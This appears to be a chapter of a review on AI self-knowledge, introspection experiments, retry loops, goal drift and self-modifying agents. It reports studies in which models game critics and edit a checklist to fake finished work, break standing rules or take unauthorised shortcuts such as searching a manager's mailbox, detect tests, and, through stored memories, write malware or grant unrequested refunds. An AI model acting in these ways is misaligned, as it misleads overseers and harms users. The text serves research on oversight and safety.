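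A model's good calibration on one task is only weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, the same model stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated in that audit. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), two models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model was overconfident when predicting dates and yes-or-no outcomes.

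The confidence a model reports sometimes carries no useful information about whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had answered. The paper cites work by Xie and colleagues suggesting that training for reward, unlike training on example answers, encourages overconfidence.

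*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns whether its answer is right. An agent needs the first estimate to decide whether to accept a job and the second to decide whether to submit its work.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might predict its own behaviour well simply because the behaviour is easy to predict. To rule this out, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared two models. They fine-tuned one model, M1, to answer questions about what it would do in response to a given prompt, and a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. If the examples contained all the information that either model could use to predict M1, M2 should have predicted M1 about as well as M1 predicted itself.

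The questions concerned small properties of short answers. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then checked the answer by running M1 on the original prompt.

On types of prompt that neither model had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

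In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without including any questions about its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. Its predictions therefore did not come only from memorised facts about its old behaviour.

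The ability is narrow, however. Before the training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even after training, they could not beat that baseline when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a model will abandon its answer when the user asks if it is sure, which matters more for safety. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

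Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 succeeds by self-simulation, internally computing what it would write and then extracting the property in question. This would explain why it fails on long outputs, which are too much to simulate in one step. It would also mean that M1 has private access to the answer it would give, but not to the process that produces it.

In other cases, a model appears to know something about itself, but a different model can work out the same thing equally well. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes research by Song and colleagues in which a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, inferred the temperature equally well, because the sentence itself contained the clues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review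 of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Detecting an injected concept

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold what the model has computed so far. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when someone changes these numbers directly. To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector v, which Lindsey then added to the activations h at one layer of the network:

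h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey counted a trial as successful only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection, named the right concept, and did so before using the word for the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model writes about bread and then infers from its own text that something is wrong. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so the injections did not simply make the model agreeable.

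By Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its report meets four criteria:

- The report is accurate.
- The report depends causally on the state it describes.
- That influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it, instead of just turning an impulse to say "bread" into words.

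Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. The ability also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, the model seemed aware of the injected concept in just two of 50 trials.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for detecting injections, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. In their account, many features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activity. Together, these features suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise produce a default answer of "no". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during injected trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

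This mechanism seems to develop after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The version of Gemma with only that initial training reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. In another family of models, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Detecting an injection and identifying its content appear to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent trials at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, whereas one would expect them to resemble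 the injected concept if the model had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their thinking and then invent an explanation.

Injections can also produce absurd reports. In 29 percent of trials at one setting, Qwen3 reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often at that setting, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it.

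### Is it introspection or a response to something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence falls short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two things. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my normal processing was disturbed". They compare this to a program that can obtain descriptions of its own variables, whereas an ordinary program only uses them.

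One popular type of experiment does not show that models have privileged access to their own activations. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Success does not require knowledge of the activations, because Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, and these matched or beat the model. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

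They found the same problem in a test of whether models can predict how strongly they hold a belief. A prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome, and the model has to predict how strongly its activations favour "Paris" or "Rome". A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did as well as Llama 3 70B or slightly better. This may be because models hold firmer beliefs about familiar things, so much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone.

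Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text stays the same while the activations change. Singh and colleagues object that the test has only normal and injected trials, so a model can succeed by noticing that something is odd without identifying the cause. They therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that recognises interventions on its activations should not report an injection in these trials.

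Four open models often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Gemma 3 27B reported one in 48.5 percent of these trials, compared with 10.9 percent of the trials with an actual injection and none of the normal trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, made the same mistake, as did the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A fifth model, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported an injection.

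Even when "prompt manipulation" was offered as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With another wording, Llama attributed 40.2 percent of injected trials to an injection and 37.6 percent to the prompt. It attributed only 17.3 percent of manipulated prompts to an injection, so its answers contained some information about the cause.

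This shows that, at least for the open models, passing Lindsey's test does not establish that a model is specifically aware of interventions on its internal states. It does not refute the finding that a change in activations can cause a correct report while the text stays fixed. It also does not settle the question for the Claude models, because outside researchers cannot alter their activations. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection, and they concede that passing their own test would not prove that a model has it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could be accurate without monitoring anything in the sense they require.

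Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that noticing an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. They asked models to say which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, or to answer "none". Three small models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials on average, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The models rarely picked out the position when the researchers wrote the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept, which answers part of the objection. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, so the percentages don't describe concepts in general.

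Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model which of nine sentences had received an injection, and trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of this stage, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. The classifier beat chance even on a network with random weights, so the network's design alone carries some trace of the injection forward. A model could learn to read such an obvious trace without being able to report why it preferred one answer to another.

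### Checking a report against its cause

Overseers mostly want to know why a model made a decision, and asking it about injected concepts does not tell them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied this more directly in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process behind the behaviour also causes the report. A report can be faithful without being grounded, as when someone correctly guesses their own motives from general knowledge of people.

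The researchers trained a Qwen3 32B model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. The training data included choices but never stated the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the preferences were random, the model could not work out the answers from common sense.

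The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to make the choices but never became good at describing them.

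Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported faithfully. For every model, they measured which newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and computed how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check against behaviour.

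However, the two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a report is wrong. The preferences were also much simpler than the reasons behind most real decisions, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

### What overseers can learn from self-reports

A coding agent might finish a repair and report that it is 98 percent sure the code is correct and that it noticed nothing unusual. Both statements could be wrong, and they could lead a busy developer to skip a check. In the study of AI-generated portraits, one of the best models from June 2026 accepted a fake as genuine with a confidence of 95. Details in a self-report can also mislead. When Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept, it often described how the concept felt or stood out, but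 Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be embellishments.

A model's report that nothing is wrong can be even less informative. Lederman and Mahowald found that when models denied an injection, the signal for "yes" over "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times stronger than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. Macar and colleagues found that removing the activity associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Training a model to be cautious about claiming inner states may therefore also make it deny changes that its network has detected.

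A model's report about itself can depend on its internal activity and still be false. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activity, which supports introspection, but altering that activity could also make the model claim an intention it never had.

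Self-checking has a different weakness, because the misunderstanding that causes an error can also hide it. In the study of open conjectures, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as a complete proof. Suppose a coding agent gets 20 repairs in 100 wrong. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of the faulty repairs would let six through. If the agent reviews its own work and misses 80 percent, because it still relies on the wrong theory that led to the errors, 16 would get through. A self-check can still help decide which work needs attention first or when to change approach, but a developer who treats it as an independent review will overestimate how much has been checked.

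Better self-knowledge would also bring risks. Binder and colleagues point out that a model might infer how people are evaluating or deploying it by examining its own knowledge. They did not measure this directly, and their trained models did not consistently improve on most tasks in a benchmark of self-knowledge and awareness of circumstances. Still, if a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The same concern applies when researchers alter a model's activations as part of a safety test. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of fine-tuning enabled a model to detect up to 95.5 percent of such changes without false alarms. A model that detects the change may respond to the interference as well as to the concept the researchers wanted to study.

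Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, but this record is incomplete. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Overseers therefore depend more on the model's own account of what it did, or on tools that read its activations directly. Such tools can sometimes find what the model fails to report. Rubin and colleagues' classifier did this, but they had to train it on hundreds of examples with known answers.

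## Changing strategy within a single task

An agent that doubts its own work can respond by trying again, which is control in Nelson and Narens's sense. Trying again can change its behaviour a great deal even though its weights, scaffold and stored notes stay the same.

### The retry loop

An agent that revises its work makes an attempt, gets or writes a critique, plans a change and tries again. If x is the task, y an attempt and c a critique, the next attempt comes from

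y(k+1) ~ M(· | x, y(1), c(1), …, y(k), c(k)),

where M is the model and "~" means that the model draws its output from the probabilities it assigns to possible texts. M is the same in every round. Only the text it reads gets longer.

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticises its own drafts. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a version in which one call to the model judges the draft and another rewrites it using all earlier drafts and critiques. This repeats until the judge approves or the budget runs out. Reflexion, another early form of the loop from 2023, bases its revisions on rewards from the environment, whereas Self-Refine's feedback comes entirely from the model (Kim, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*).

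In the payments example, an agent using Reflexion would run the tests, write itself a reminder that the remaining failures all involve dates, and read the reminder before its next attempt. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that Reflexion's developers presented this as "verbal reinforcement learning" because the feedback goes into a memory buffer rather than the weights. If the scaffold clears the buffer when the task ends, nothing carries over to the next task.

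Reasoning models now do much of this within a single response, without a scaffold. They propose an approach, identify a problem with it, and start again, often marking the change with a word such as "wait". This is convenient but gives the developer less control. A scaffold lets the developer set the number of rounds and choose the critic's input. In a reasoning model, the attempt and the critique share one context, and part of the process may never appear as text.

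How much the loop helps depends on the feedback. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality rose for about three rounds and then levelled off. In the *ATLAS* experiments, the critic approved most first drafts, so the loop usually ended after one check. Later attempts can also stay too close to early guesses. Unit tests and other outside checks give more precise feedback, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they suit only tasks with a clear test of success, and that the model still has to interpret the results correctly.

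### The case that reflection makes systems safer

An agent that notices a mistake before acting on it can avoid the harm. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, builds a broader proposal on this idea. It distinguishes strategies that produce possible solutions, such as rules of thumb, from metacognitive strategies that manage them. The metacognitive strategies include seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, checking whether an outcome is plausible, and intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does not know. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. A coding agent would show similar humility if, before changing currency code it had not read, it asked the developer about that code.

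To handle everyday failures, a system could pause when its confidence falls below a threshold, then redo the step or ask for outside verification. This works only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy, and how closely it does so varies a lot between models and tasks.

The proposal is more speculative about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Johnson and colleagues doubt that developers can simply give a system the right values, because people disagree about values and change them over time. They suggest aligning AI with good ways of reasoning instead. For example, when norms conflict, a system might lean towards inaction if an action would be harmful by one of them.

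Some alignment researchers make the narrower argument that much bad behaviour in language models consists of lapses that go against most of the model's own training. An agent about to rig a unit test might stop if it first compared that plan with its instructions, much as people restrain an impulse once they think about it. If so, reflection would make models act more consistently on whatever aims they already have, even badly aligned ones. Catching more errors would also make models more capable in general, including at dangerous tasks.

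Most of this case still lacks empirical support. Johnson and colleagues report no measured safety gains. They observe that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, but acknowledge that wisdom in an AI system might look quite different. They also warn that because training usually scores a model's outputs, a model could learn to imitate wise decisions without learning the reasoning behind them.

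The few relevant measurements are mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts to a higher score. All the agents in the comparison were told not to use these shortcuts, and some also had to record their reflections on whether each result was valid. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, agents exploited a shortcut about 56 percent of the time both with the reflection step (40 of 71 runs) and without it (35 of 63). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

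Longer reasoning helped an agent switch goals in one test from *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reversed the agent's goal partway through a simulated investment task by editing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the version that reasons at length before acting showed a strong ability to switch. In another of the paper's tests, reasoning made no clear difference for the same model.

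### When the critic is a proxy

In a retry loop, the critic stands in for what the user really wants. Let Ĵ(k) be the critic's score after k revisions and J(k) the real quality. A clear sign of trouble is

Ĵ(k+1) > Ĵ(k) while J(k+1) < J(k),

meaning that the score goes up as the work gets worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an inaccurate critic need not cause this. A critic that gives every essay one point too many still ranks the essays correctly. The danger comes from errors that revision can exploit, such as a taste for long words. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call it in-context reward hacking when it happens without any change to the weights.

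Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated reward hacking with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model judged each essay against a written rubric and another copy revised it. Three human annotators rated each version, and no annotator saw more than one version from the same series. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

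A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was shown one essay at a time gave scores similar to the human ones, so the model was not simply a bad judge of essays. The gap between its scores and the human ones appeared when author and judge were shown the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human readers also rated its later essays higher. The experiment did not include reasoning models, in which attempt and critique always share a context.

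Reflecting between attempts can also lead a model to forms of cheating that it almost never finds in one attempt. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a task in which they could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look finished. After a low-reward attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again. GPT-4o mini never cheated successfully in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2 percent of runs with reflection.

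Extra attempts alone do not explain that difference. If the chance of cheating in a single attempt had been as high as three in 10,000, the researchers would very probably have seen a case, and ten independent attempts at that rate would include a case of cheating only about 0.3 percent of the time. Other models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, cheated in up to 97 percent of runs. But the task offered no honest route to a high reward, so these rates do not measure how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the code that calculated their reward.

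Those models are now old, but later measurements show that revision remains unreliable. Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into web code, judge the result and revise it seven times. An automatic measure scored each version against the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772; 41.6 percent of the tables got worse and 23.9 percent got better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed because gains and losses cancelled out.

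Some revisions were better than the first version, but the judge could not reliably pick them out. With the answer key, choosing the best of the eight versions each time would have raised the average for the financial tables by 0.019. Choosing by the judge's score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how Kim broke ties.

Kim repeated the loop without the judge's comments, with only a general instruction to improve the table, and the decline was the same size in the 99 tables that both runs completed. The decline was therefore not reward hacking of the kind Pan and colleagues found. It seems to come from rewriting work that was already right. An instruction to preserve the table's structure reduced severe losses but produced no overall improvement.

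Wahi reports a more typical case of a misleading score. In a production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge favored, while precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Because that prompt was meant for reuse, the trick could spread to later inputs, whereas a trick that an agent discovers within one conversation may affect only one answer.

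### Reasoning about one's own goals

A model might also reflect on its goals. Some alignment researchers argue that a sufficiently capable model will eventually reason about what it is ultimately trying to do, and may reach conclusions that its training never covered. They assume that it behaves well at the start and has no hidden aim. Their argument has five premises:

1. Long tasks require an agent to reason about goals. An agent sorting product reviews has to remember that the purpose is to assess the product, and it will do better if it considers why the user wants to know.
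2. No sharp line separates such questions from questions about the agent's highest goal. After asking why the user wants something, the agent can ask why it does what users want.
3. The answer is uncertain. Developers train a model to be helpful, to avoid harm and to solve problems, and the result is spread across its weights. Several different goals would fit its past behaviour.
4. Reasoning can take the model beyond the situations in its training, because it can consider hypothetical ones, such as what its values would imply if it were in charge.
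5. The model's conclusions can influence its actions.

A model might decide, for instance, that avoiding harm matters most and that this requires overruling people for their own safety. It might also conclude that following instructions just means following suggestions in its context, including ones it wrote itself.

Critics can reply that language models may have no highest goal to discover, only habits that suit different contexts. A model that reflected on itself might conclude this and carry on as before. Defenders answer that developers are training models to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks, because customers want work done. An agent without a settled goal might also adopt one permanently if a task seemed to demand full commitment. These points make it likely that future agents will have firmer goals, but not that reflection will change them.

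An agent has no obvious reason to question a goal it already has, since an agent told to fetch coffee will not succeed by deciding to do something else. But it does have a reason to clarify a vague goal, and it may reinterpret the goal in the process. Training on long tasks should discourage this, because it penalises agents that stray from the task. However, that pressure weakens once agents stop straying in training, so it may be only just strong enough to keep them on task in the situations that training includes. The same training also rewards agents for working out what an unclear instruction means.

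Optimists expect reflection to make a model's values more coherent, as it often does for people. A kind ten-year-old seldom grows into a cruel adult. Critics usually reply that people keep their empathy and desire for approval while they reflect, whereas a language model may have nothing comparable to constrain its conclusions. More coherent values could also be further from what the developers intended, if the model resolves a conflict between two values in favour of the wrong one.

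The premises about subgoals and hypothetical situations are hard to dispute. The last premise is less secure, because a model can write that it has found a new purpose and then finish its task as usual. To test it, researchers would have to prompt long reasoning about goals and then measure what the model does as well as what it says. In a loosely related observation, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 left its assigned task or role within 50 turns in about 13 percent of certain automated tests, entering what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Long exchanges can evidently displace a task, but in this case the model did not reason its way to a new goal.

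### Goal drift over long tasks

Researchers have better evidence about goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed for the opposite goal, without ever ordering a change. The main drift score was

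drift = φ(undisturbed) − φ(under pressure),

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. An agent that invested 80 percent this way when undisturbed and 60 percent under pressure would score 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for a profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues link the drift to pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the context got longer.

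Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better, but their resistance is fragile. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. An agent that hands work to another model can therefore pass on its drift through the context alone.

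Coding agents can drift from their instructions within a few requests. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 requests per run and one standing rule, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini started with no violations, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The pattern was the same when a second model was used to check only for deliberate violations. There was little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

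GPT-5 mini disregarded an explicit instruction because of comments that anyone with access to the code could have written, although a security engineer might approve of its choice. Such comments can also lead an agent to abandon a protective rule, as when Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising user records. The codebases were small, though, and the rules were somewhat artificial.

Agents also exceed their instructions without being pressured to. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft an email was allowed to use the contact record provided, but could also search a manager's mailbox for more detail. The models that completed more than 90 percent of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 percent of the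 tasks, but only 40 percent without an unauthorised step. Most tasks could be completed within the limits, since at least one run did so on 86 percent of the tasks analysed.

These figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues chose tasks whose shortcuts trial models had already tended to take. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent of them. The most common violation was collecting too much data early on, and many of these cases would show up in a short test, unlike the violations that built up over GPT-5 mini's requests.

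Drift probably has several causes. According to *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), in some cases the goal is missing from later contexts, and in others it is present but the model loses track of what it refers to. Neither fits GPT-5 mini well, because its rule stayed in the system prompt and the model broke it deliberately. Drift can also be hard to distinguish from sensible adjustment, because agents have to adapt their subgoals to do long tasks at all (*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026).

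Developers commonly respond with written plans and checks before an agent declares a task complete. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent may not follow its plan, and a final check may find a deviation only after much of the work is done. Monitoring each step is also difficult, because drift can develop through actions that each look reasonable. When Cao and colleagues tried a scaffold that separates planning from execution, agents overstepped less but completed far fewer tasks cleanly.

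### The same weights outside the tested range

GPT-5 mini had the same weights at the ninth request as at the first. A developer who had tested it on single requests would have correctly found no violations there. Ordinary learning produces new weights, which give the developer an obvious reason to test again. A growing context can change the model's behaviour without producing a new version to test.

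Safety tests therefore need to cover long runs in which the agent can fail and try again, including some that begin with another model's mistakes. They can't cover every context an agent might build up, so developers also need a way to notice drift during use. If they notice it, they can fix it by ending the session and starting a new one from the state they tested, as long as the agent has not saved anything that the new session will load.

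## Changes that persist through memory, tools and self-training

Once an agent saves something from a task, restarting it no longer returns it to the state the developer tested. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, stored lessons raised a coding agent's success rate on 50 programming problems from 46 to 60 percent. But such lessons also made the agent much more likely to write malware on request.

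### From one task to the next

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe agent memory as a sequence of three stages: abstraction, storage and retrieval. In the payments example, the scaffold might ask the model to condense the log of the finished repair into a short lesson, such as "when date tests fail, check the time-zone setting first". It stores this text, often with an embedding, a list of numbers that resembles the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a new task x arrives, the scaffold finds the entries closest to it, mem(x), and adds them to the context. The agent's output is then

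y = π([x; mem(x)]),

where π is the agent's policy and the brackets mean that the model reads the task and the lessons together.

Some memory systems, such as Agent Workflow Memory, extract step-by-step procedures from a fixed collection of past tasks and freeze them before the agent goes into use. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons during use. After each task, the agent judges its own performance and stores what it learned from success or failure, so it approves its own changes to memory.

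An agent can save a tool in much the same way. It writes a function and adds a name, a description and a list of inputs. In later tasks it finds the description among its available tools and can run the function without writing it again. Workflows usually come from an optimiser that tries different arrangements of model calls on practice tasks and keeps the one with the best score.

An agent may reuse a stored lesson in circumstances where it is no longer good advice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, concludes that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority than it originally had. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a household simulator. One stored lesson advises the agent to focus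 on the objects its task requires and avoid distractions, which is sensible when the task is to switch on a desk lamp. The agent receives the same lesson with a request to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on.

### Four routes to unsafe behaviour

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases where an agent changes itself in unintended ways that lead to harm. They tested memory, tools, self-training and workflows separately, using models from 2025 or earlier.

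The main memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent first worked on 50 ordinary programming problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts into memory. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. Without the memory, it refused 99.4 percent of these requests and carried out one (0.6 percent). With the memory, it refused 54.4 percent and carried out 20.6 percent. The other 25 percent of answers received intermediate grades because the code was irrelevant or only partly worked.

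The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in memory. The original prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also encouraged it to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task. Giving the same encouragement to an agent with an irrelevant memory would have shown how much the lessons contributed.

A record of past success can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of six earlier interactions and their outcomes. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund nobody had requested because the history showed that refunds earned high satisfaction scores. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user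 with a similar wound to call emergency services, explaining that safety had to override the low ratings such advice had received.

None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases in one run, and GPT-5, the most resistant model, in 14. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these results show how readily a model follows a bad track record, but not how often an agent would build one up.

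To examine that, Shao and colleagues had an agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and accumulate its own history. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted refunds as a general strategy, and its safety had fallen sharply. The feedback may have been unusually perverse, though, because the published instructions for the simulated evaluator reserve high scores for representatives who lie about a product.

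The tool test used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first extracts a harmless archive and may save a tool for doing so. It must then extract a second archive, which might contain a file path crafted to reach outside the intended folder. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. In 34.5 percent of cases the saved tool was insecure, and in 31 percent the agent used a secure tool unsafely, typically by omitting a security check. The experiment had no comparison in which agents did the second task from scratch, so it cannot show whether saving the tool made them less safe. Reuse more clearly caused the problem in another example, where an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then applied it to medical data and left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

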